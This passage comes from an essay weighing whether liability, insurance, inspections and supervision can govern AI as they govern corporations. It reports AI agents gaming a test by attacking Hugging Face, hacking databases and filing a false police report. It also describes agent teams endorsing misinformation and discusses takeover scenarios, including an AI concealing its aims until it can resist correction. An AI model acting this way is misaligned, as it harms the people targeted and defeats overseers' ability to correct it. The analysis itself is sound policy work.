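Charities and companies can hoard money in the same way, so the example does not by itself show that AI is different. But it weakens Grace's reassurance, because the harm from a slightly wrong goal depends both on how close that goal is to the right one and on what a capable agent would do with it.

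### What more employees cannot do

The fullest list of differences comes from *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. It begins with the kinds of work that improve when more people join in. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because teams can work on different parts at the same time. But a company of Microsoft's size that wanted to win a game of Go in 2010 could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov, when he was world chess champion, beat a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet. According to the entry, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are often worse strategists than their own chief executives.

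AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, makes a similar point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence of speed, of numbers and of quality. It argues that companies come close only to superintelligence of numbers. A company could not write an operating system in a minute however many programmers it hired, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity.

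Arbital then lists abilities that a superintelligent AI could have and a company lacks. The main ones are:

- **Serial speed.** The AI could think and act faster than people can react, whereas a company is no faster than its staff.
- **Copying.** It could run more copies of itself as more computing power became available.
- **Coordination.** Those copies would cooperate perfectly, and the AI could also enlarge a single mind instead of linking many minds through meetings and memos.
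- **Self-improvement.** It could rewrite its own algorithms, while a company cannot redesign its employees' brains.

These advantages could reinforce one another until the AI no longer had to bargain with anyone. States often have conflicting goals but do not destroy each other, partly because each has something to fear or gain from the others. A company likewise must deal with rivals, governments and trading partners, and its managers may face personal penalties. Arbital claims that an agent that could simply dismantle the others would have no such reason for restraint.

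One published reply to Grace makes the same case. A company contains only a small fraction of humanity, its members only partly share its aims, and getting them to work together is hard, so it has no clear way of becoming stronger than everyone else. AI systems could become that strong because competition keeps making their tasks harder. If one political party has an AI system that is very good at placing advertisements, the other party needs a system that can beat it. The writers expect developers to keep building stronger systems until some could overpower humanity.

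This reasoning is incomplete if everyone else is also getting stronger. The Spanish conquest of the Inca empire began with 168 soldiers, and a smaller force could have done it with modern weapons. Yet no single soldier today can seize a country, because the other soldiers also have modern weapons, and soldiers who plot together have to trust one another. AI systems that watched each other could make a takeover similarly difficult. The argument from growing strength therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems would cooperate against people.

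Arbital's list also has a weakness, because it compares real companies with an imaginary machine, the "paperclip maximiser", whose goal is to turn everything within reach into paperclips. One item on the list is that the machine really is motivated to kill all humans. This item assumes the machine's goals, so it cannot help to show that real AI systems will have dangerous ones. The four abilities are more useful, because existing systems now show each of them at least partly.

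### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The uncertainty is large. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate from a combined index of benchmarks was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that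 METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this by November 2026 at under 4%, even using the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the METR report that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic had told investors only that it might be about to pass it.

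In 2022 Grace pointed out that a feedback loop need not produce an explosion, since technology has always helped to improve technology and some loops are slow. That is still true, but less reassuring than it was. A loop that doubles the pace of progress within about a year is fast by the standards of any other industry, though it still leaves people months rather than minutes to respond.

The loop also currently runs through a company made up of people and AI, rather than inside a single machine as Arbital imagined. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. An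 AI company can now redesign the AI part of its workforce, which weakens Arbital's contrast between a machine that can redesign its own mind and a company that cannot redesign its staff.

Whether such a company could leave its rivals behind depends on how fast those rivals are moving. Arbital considers two projects two months apart. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower does not, after a year the leader has made twenty-four months' worth of progress and the follower twelve, so the gap has grown from two months' worth to fourteen. If both double their pace, the gap stays the same. OpenAI also reports that coding agents are speeding up its research, which suggests that Anthropic's lead, if it has one, may grow less than METR's estimate for Anthropic alone would imply.

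### Copies that get in each other's way

Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together, so copying is no longer hypothetical. Perfect cooperation is harder to find, because copies of one model share their training but may have different instructions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of Anthropic's model Claude booking a trip, one with instructions to fly to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. It is hard to say whether these are collaborators or competitors. Agents that are unsure of each other's intentions will hedge and protect themselves, as people do.

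In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents built on the same model, with roles such as manager, specialist and intern. In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy had to advise a client on a problem that had led real companies into trouble with American regulators. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow, a problem that the lender Countrywide had tackled with discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Opus 4.1 model, the teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the researchers measured ethics by adherence to principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, and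 the teams scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point scale. The gap was 2.27 points after the researchers excluded every case in which an agent refused the work.

In the transcripts, the agents failed in ways familiar from badly run human organisations. Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole. Some agents with broader roles objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although it had itself developed a more balanced method. These failures are some of the best evidence for premise 2, because here the same model behaved worse after the researchers put it into an organisation.

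Replacing the model is a less familiar remedy, because no company can exchange all its employees overnight for more conscientious ones with the same skills. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, although it persisted in full for the news recommender. The results also varied by developer, since the two GPT models in the study showed no general gap. All the models are old by the standards of late 2026. But an update can also introduce the same fault into every copy at once, while a company with a dishonest employee usually has honest ones too.

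### Where unreliability helps and where it does not

AI agents still fail often. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for agents doing the company's own research work. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Although the tasks were demanding and the agents had to finish them without help, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine that outwits all of humanity.

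How much protection this unreliability gives depends on the kind of harm. A plan that needed five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, would work about 2% of the time. But if an attack needs only one success and ten agents each make an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Copies of a model tend to fail in the same places, which would lower the second figure, and an agent on a long plan can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, which would raise the first. Even so, unreliability is a better defence against a long, secret campaign than against many agents attempting a task that only one of them has to complete.

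Companies can also make success more likely by trying more times, but they have to pay wages for every extra attempt, and each one adds to the risk that someone will talk. An extra attempt by an AI agent mostly takes computing time. So an average success rate that would make a human employee useless may be enough for a large group of agents to do harm, and AISafety.info's superintelligence of numbers matters more for AI agents than for companies.

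### Which dangers the comparison covers

A regulator who has dealt with salespeople on commission would recognise both a chatbot that hides a defect to make a sale and a support team that closes tickets without solving problems. The target is wrong in the same way, customers suffer the same kind of loss, and everyone can still put things right afterwards. For harms like these, premise 2 is probably true, and experience with companies is good evidence about what AI will do.

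The Hugging Face attack also had a familiar cause, since the agents were trying to get a good result on a test, a motive many schools have shared. Its scale was less familiar. A company that wanted hundreds of skilled burglars would have to find them, and some would refuse, whereas OpenAI could start as many agents as its computers could run. That difference is one of degree, but it matters to anyone who has been protected from organised crime by the difficulty of recruiting people to commit it.

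The speed of AI progress matters in a similar way, because institutions need time to correct mistakes. If progress doubled in speed, a legislature that spent two years on a law for AI would face as much technical change as four years used to bring. A court could likewise find itself ruling on a system that its developer replaced a year earlier.

The comparison between companies and AI is weakest for a permanent loss of human control. Governments can correct a company late because they remain stronger than it is, as the British state did with the East India Company. No AI system has shown that it could escape correction for good, and today's systems still rely on people for chips, electricity and most of their instructions. But if Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right about the next two years, that reliance may shrink quickly, and no company on record has become stronger than everyone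 else. Premise 2 therefore seems right about why advanced AI would be dangerous, but its claim about the size of the danger seems unproven.

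## Liability and other general law applied after harm

Premise 3 holds that general tools have kept the danger from corporations and states tolerable. The tool people most often propose for AI is liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations, the agent deletes patient records, and people die because their surgeons lack information. Under negligence, the families must show that the hospital or the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths. Under strict liability, which covers some defective products and activities such as blasting, they can win even if the defendant was careful. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Consumer-protection law bans unfair and deceptive business practices, so an attorney general could sue the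 developer for advertising the agent as safe, without proving that the agent caused any particular death.

Vicarious liability fits AI agents badly, even though they do the work of employees. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, an employer is vicariously liable only when an employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence), and courts do not treat software as something that can commit one. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the standard American restatement of agency law, regards an AI agent as a tool that its developer creates and its user deploys, however independently it works. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, welcomes this view as an answer to Silicon Valley's sales talk. But it could leave some victims with a claim only against the developer. A hospital must pay for harm caused by a careless clerk even if it chose and trained him well, but it may owe nothing for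 harm caused by software it chose and supervised well. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the law can avoid such gaps by attributing what an AI system does to the people behind it, without making the system a legal person.

### How large a penalty has to be

Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them gives companies a reason to take care. A company that causes harm by skipping a precaution can expect to lose the penalty multiplied by the probability that a court makes it pay. It will take the harm as seriously as a loss of its own only if this expected loss is at least as large as the harm, so the penalty must be at least the harm divided by that probability. If a court would make the company pay only half the time, for example, the penalty must be at least twice the harm.

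The probability that a company is held liable for harm caused by its AI may be low. Victims may never learn that an AI agent was involved, the evidence is often on the company's own servers, and a court may be unable to determine which of several systems caused the loss. Financial crime shows how low such a probability can be. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, soniafpearson's essay on whether money could be used to discipline AI agents, cites a United Nations estimate that officials seize less than 1% of laundered criminal proceeds.

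Now suppose that skipping a precaution would cause $10 billion of harm and that the company would have to pay one time in ten. The penalty needs to be $10 billion divided by 0.1, or $100 billion. If the company has only $20 billion in assets, a court can take no more than that, so the company's expected loss is 0.1 × $20 billion, or $2 billion. A precaution that cost $3 billion and prevented the harm would save society $7 billion. The company would still skip it, because $3 billion is more than its expected loss.

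Liability deters a company only up to the value of what a court can seize. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell formalised in the 1980s. For a company with $20 billion, raising the penalty from $100 billion to $1 trillion would add no deterrence. Soniafpearson compares this to telling a ten-year-old that a mistake will cost him $10 million rather than $10,000. If the company has only a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, liability properly deters it only from harms of up to $2 billion.

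The largest developers are much richer than this. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so it could pay the penalty in the example, though painfully. The problem is worse for younger companies that have borrowed heavily to compete, and for any company whose products could cause trillions of dollars in harm. It also grows with the potential gain. Unlike a richer and more established company, one that can lose only $20 billion has a reason to gamble on winning a market worth hundreds of billions.

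Penalties cannot deter human extinction because no court would survive to impose them, so p is zero and H/p is undefined. A developer's managers would die too, which gives them some reason for care, but no law could add to it. Their own lives are also a tiny part of what they would be putting at risk. Some people accept a serious chance of death to achieve a goal, as mountaineers do, and a manager who did so with AI would be accepting it for eight billion others. A disaster that destroyed the courts but left people alive would be equally hard to deter. To reduce these risks, a legislature has to use law that applies before harm occurs, or use liability for smaller accidents as a substitute.

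### Penalties for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts be allowed to add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been far worse. These damages would reflect the disaster that did not happen. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one occurred, since afterwards the developer or the court might no longer exist.

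The size of the award follows from the same reasoning as H/p. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. If the developer pays only after near misses, each award has to be ten times that for the developer to face the full expected cost in advance. That is $10 billion, which the company with $20 billion could pay.

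Damages for the risk of extinction would be too large to pay. American agencies value a life saved at around $10 million, so eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all has an expected cost of $80 billion, and if near misses are as likely as assumed above, the award would have to be $800 billion. Weil's proposal therefore extends liability to a range of disasters that ordinary damages would not cover, but it deters only part of the risk of extinction.

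Weil's scheme would also require American courts to award punitive damages for merely risky conduct, when they normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, that would limit the award to less than $500 million, a small fraction of the $10 billion the example requires. The Court has allowed juries to consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which gives Weil's supporters an argument for larger awards. But a jury would then have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred, and experts' estimates of that chance differ by factors of a thousand or more.

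The proposal also depends on near misses happening and on someone finding out about them. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction might give no warning. A developer that expected to pay $10 billion for an incident would have a strong reason to keep it quiet. OpenAI might have disclosed less about the Hugging Face attack if each admission had added billions to its liability. The proposal would therefore work best alongside a duty to report incidents, which could well be a rule written for AI.

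### Insurance and pooled funds

Few drivers could pay for a five-car pile-up, so governments make them buy insurance. Soniafpearson suggests the same approach for AI agents, and it applies to developers as well. In the earlier example, the company could cover the first $20 billion of a $100 billion penalty and insure the other $80 billion. An insurer that knew the company had skipped the precaution would expect to pay 0.1 × $80 billion, so it would charge at least $8 billion. With an $8 billion premium and its own expected loss of $2 billion, skipping the precaution would cost the company $10 billion, which equals the expected harm and is more than the $3 billion cost of the precaution.

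This works only if insurers can tell which developers are careful. Car insurers have millions of accidents to learn from, but insurers of frontier AI have a few years of incidents, often involving models that developers have since replaced. If premiums do not track risk, insurance makes matters worse because an insured company no longer fears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. California also does not let insurers cover punitive damages, which make up $90 billion of the $100 billion penalty.

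Pooling fails if all the accidents come at once. Suppose a thousand businesses use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance this year of causing $1 billion of harm. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about ten of them, costing $10 billion, and will very rarely see more than twenty. But if every business uses the same model, and the danger is a defect in that model, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance of a $1 trillion bill. The average cost is the same, but no insurer could pay that bill. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank identifies this correlated risk as one of the features that distinguish AI entities from ordinary firms. He also observes that people can create such entities at almost no cost, so an owner could divide a risky business among many of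 them, each with almost no assets to seize.

According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that the whole insurance industry together might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the statement is not a forecast, but it does make it hard to argue that private insurance could cover the worst cases.

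Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not fully cover a reactor accident and utilities would not build reactors without cover. Congress responded by passing the Price–Anderson Act in 1957. Under the current version, the operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do for the victims.

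The pool has never faced a severe test. Insurers paid out about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, well within the private cover. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, and an accident on that scale would exhaust the American fund several times over. To create a $100 billion fund, ten AI developers would have to pledge $10 billion each. They would at least have a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But the cap means that nobody in the industry pays for damage above it, and deterrence matters most for accidents that large. Price–Anderson is also a statute for a single technology, so it is weak support for premise 5.

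Soniafpearson also considers requiring a minimum amount of capital, as regulators do with banks, so that there is always something to seize. The requirement would make developers more cautious, but money held in reserve cannot pay for research or computing power. If one country set the requirement very high, developers might move elsewhere. The 2008 financial crisis also showed that a bank can meet the legal minimum and still be unable to cover its losses, because its balance sheet does not capture all the risks it has taken.

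### The cases now in court

States are already using general law against AI companies. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026). The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice and conversations that put vulnerable users at risk. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

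Such cases can be expensive. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had earlier agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That is nearly everything the company in the earlier example owned, but less than a third of Meta's 2024 profit. Whether $18 billion is enough to deter depends on how much harm Meta did and how likely it was to face a penalty, neither of which is known.

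Consumer law is also poorly suited to preventing disasters, because penalties set per violation can depend more on the number of violations than on the danger. At California's rate of $2,500 per violation, a misleading sentence shown on ten million screens could carry a theoretical maximum penalty of $25 billion. One reckless experiment that nearly caused a disaster might count as only a handful of violations. The law was designed for sellers who cheat many people a little, and it works well for chatbots that cause the same kind of harm.

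Families have brought private suits too. Tech Policy Press counted more than a dozen against OpenAI in October. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025 for negligence and for selling a defective product. OpenAI denied causing his death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that product-liability claims could proceed if they concerned the design of a chatbot app rather than the ideas in its output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

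These suits are the best current evidence for premise 4. Plaintiffs could sue without waiting for a statute on chatbots, and courts have been willing to hear their cases. But liability handles harms like these comparatively well, because the victims are identifiable and the product was made by a known company that can pay.

In November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued over harm that has mostly not happened yet. They asked the Superior Court in San Francisco for an order, rather than damages, to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta also used. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's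 *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

The groups first allege that OpenAI's agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and got into an Australian government healthcare database, and that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They then quote the companies' leaders, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They contend that the companies know their systems are dangerous, have no reliable way of controlling them, and continue anyway. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

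If the suit succeeded, it would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because a court order works in advance and does not depend on anyone's ability to pay. The statute allows judges to block an unfair practice that a business only "proposes" to engage in. But winning will be difficult. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its resources on countering the practice. That may help the groups, but they must still show that building a more capable model is unlawful or unfair. The companies will probably reply that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry. Even a partial victory would complicate the case for general institutions, because a judge who let development continue on certain conditions would have to write them, and they would amount to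 AI-specific rules from someone with no technical staff.

### Agents with nobody behind them

In all these cases the plaintiffs know whom to sue. P. A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, thinks the Hugging Face case shows that corporate liability can work, but adds that it does not cover agents with no owner (*The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, 2026). An owner may die or disappear while the agent keeps running, or someone may release an agent on purpose, with no activity logs and with cryptocurrency to pay its bills. An agent may also belong to a shell company with no assets, or to someone in a country whose courts will not cooperate. Agents can also create further agents, until nobody can trace the last one to a person.

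Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, applies five areas of existing law to AI agents in a 2026 article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on three kinds of deployment. In the first, one firm builds and runs the agent. In the second, the developer and the deployer are separate but known, and in the third, neither can be identified. All five fail in the third case, at different points, because there is nobody to bear responsibility.

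Changing the doctrine doesn't help, because each one requires a person or business to hold liable. Agency law requires a principal who authorised the agent, and product liability requires a manufacturer or seller. Enterprise liability requires a business, which pays for the harms typical of its operations. Negligence requires a person who should have been more careful. Strict liability drops the question of care, but someone must still have sold the product or carried on the dangerous activity. Without such a defendant, p in the deterrence rule is zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter.

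Rajagopalan does not think legal personhood would solve this. For two thousand years, she argues, the law has given legal standing to things that are not human, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, and each has acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, punish and replace. An AI agent given only personhood could be named in a lawsuit, but it would have no representative and no assets, and there would be no means of making it stop. Some scholars would fill these gaps by giving the agent a corporate shell that holds money and can be sued. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt doubts whether penalties and monitoring designed for people would work at all on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

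It is unclear how much this gap matters today. The incidents in the November complaint all involve well-known developers, and ownerless agents may still be rare. General law also works badly when nobody can find the culprit, as with some hit-and-run drivers. People don't usually conclude from this that negligence law has failed, but societies have supplemented it by requiring number plates and insurance and, in many places, by setting up funds for the victims of drivers whom the police never trace.

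Rajagopalan's remedy resembles this. She would require registration of agents, identification when they act, verification, proof of financial backing, records over the agent's lifetime and a way to suspend it. She takes these requirements from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. Maritime law is especially relevant because a court can seize and sell a ship whose owner is bankrupt or unknown, and because authorities can act against a ship merely because it has no nationality. She would similarly require companies to refuse service to an agent that cannot show that it is registered. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, also proposes registration, and draws on how governments register corporations and number securities.

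Each regime on Rajagopalan's list is a set of rules for a particular technology, adopted because ordinary liability was not enough on its own. Her article is therefore evidence against the strong version of the argument, but it is compatible with the weak version, which holds that the five old doctrines can take over once someone can trace an agent to a person or company. The tracing will be incomplete. Soniafpearson expects that checks by companies that rent out computing power would mostly catch agents that would tend to obey the law anyway. The checks would also miss people who run an open model on their own machines.

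## Supervision, inspection and internal checks in large companies

Liability works by making companies fear having to pay damages later, so it does little to prevent harm that nobody could pay for or trace. Premise 3 also relies on tools that can be used before anyone is hurt. Suppose a factory stores ammonia behind a worn valve. An inspector who visits once can notice the valve, fine the factory for breaking a safety rule and order a repair. A supervisor watches the same company for years, reads its internal records, asks why maintenance spending has fallen, and can press managers to act even if they have broken no specific rule. American bank examiners supervise banks this way.

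A company usually picks and pays its outside auditors, such as the accountants who check its books for investors, and this gives them a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Outside reviewers of AI developers mostly depend on the company they are reviewing. METR, for example, could spend eleven weeks inside Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it.

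Companies also have internal checks. A compliance department turns the law into procedures, trains staff and reports breaches to senior managers or the board. Independent directors don't work for the company or have large business ties to it, so they can question or dismiss the chief executive without risking their livelihood. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, directors also have a duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore the problems reported. Shareholders can sue directors who breach this duty, but they have to show bad faith, so directors who acted honestly usually win even if their system was poor.

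### Workplace inspections

The best evidence on inspections concerns injuries at work. California's safety regulator picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have inspected but did not. Relative to the comparison firms, injury rates fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

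The regulator chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it had drawn from, so they could not use a random comparison group. Instead, they matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region. The US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title, therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate. Injury rates in the two groups had moved together before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely but does not rule it out.

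A federal lottery that selected workplaces for inspection later allowed a cleaner test. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the study, covers 13,251 workplaces, most with two to four times the national injury rate. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years than those not selected. A difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time even if inspections had no effect. The estimate is probably too low, because a fifth of the selected workplaces never had an inspection and a quarter of those not selected had one within the next three years. A later analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.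 Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented.

That effect is small but very cost-effective, and it supports premise 3 for this kind of harm. But it depends on conditions that AI may not meet. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard and knows what guard it should have, whereas nobody can yet tell by inspecting a model that it will misbehave in some unusual situation.

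### Savings banks without supervisors

Showing that supervision works is harder, because supervisors spend most of their time on the banks that worry them. A bank with many supervisors may then look riskier than one with few, even if the supervisors are helping. An office move in 1983 avoided this problem. The regional authority that supervised savings banks in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who moved were field supervisors, and they had nearly 500 savings banks to watch. Later in the decade, three savings banks per supervisor was normal.

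*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) uses the move as a natural experiment, comparing federally chartered savings banks in the five states with those in the rest of the country, which had to follow nearly the same rules. Before the move, risky property investments made up about 7.5% of these banks' assets. Afterwards the share rose by about 5 percentage points more in the five states than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points after adjusting for local conditions and differences between the banks. In early 1986 other regions agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

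A few extra percentage points of assets in risky loans were enough to ruin a savings bank. For every $100 million of assets, the average savings bank had about $3.5 million of its owners' money to absorb losses, and less than $1 million by a stricter measure. Losing a fifth of an extra $5 million in risky loans would have wiped out the smaller sum. Resolving failed savings banks in the five states cost about 48 percentage points more as a share of assets than elsewhere, and still about 30 points more after adjustments. These banks were also about three times as likely to have been short of the required capital a year before they closed, which suggests that officials left hopeless cases open for longer.

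Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with Missouri, neither of which produced much oil, which suggests that the Texan oil boom does not explain it. They also found no increase in risk at similar commercial banks in the five states, which had the same customers as the savings banks but different supervisors. The later journal version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reports that savings banks with less oversight also grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

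This is strong evidence that supervision restrains companies in a way that written rules alone do not, but it applies to a narrower range of cases than premise 3 needs. The government insured the deposits, so depositors had little reason to monitor the bank, and owners with almost nothing left to lose had a strong incentive to gamble. Investors in an AI developer can lose their whole stake, which gives them some reason to watch it, though they would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. The experiment also measured the effect of removing nearly all supervision, rather than adding more. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* provides better evidence on adding more. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the largest banks in a Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that rank lower in their own districts. The banks with more attention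 held safer loans and were less volatile, and they grew just as fast.

### What deters corporate crime

In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of what deters corporate crime, from price-fixing to pollution. They grouped the measures into laws, punishments, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did not do so in every type of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and individual managers. A regulator who can advise, then warn, then prosecute seems to achieve more than one who can do only one of these.

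The same team had been more cautious two years earlier, when Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) called the overall results of *Corporate Crime Deterrence* "inconclusive". They found that regulatory policy had a consistent effect only on individuals, and that its effects on companies varied in direction. The finding is not secure, because it moved from managers to companies between the team's two reviews. The evaluation group 3ie, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review and high confidence in Simpson and colleagues', which is another reason to prefer the cautious reading.

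Studies with weaker designs also tended to show larger effects, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages. Punishment by itself had few significant effects in the 2014 review, which weakens the case for relying mainly on fines and damages. Both reviews found an advantage in combining measures, but that finding comes from a small number of studies.

### Why Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted late

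A bank's long-term bonds lose value when interest rates rise. If the bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond yielding 1.5%, and new bonds then yield 4%, it can sell the old one for only about $80. The bank can wait ten years and get its $100 back, unless depositors want their money first. Silicon Valley Bank had bought many such bonds before rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, and many belonged to technology start-ups that shared investors and heard the same rumours.

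On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on the sale of securities. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals on 10 March, the day California's regulator closed the bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure, supervisors' examinations in 2020, 2021 and 2022 found weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but supervisors issued no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they had finished. Officials did not lower its overall rating until August 2022, according to the central bank's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

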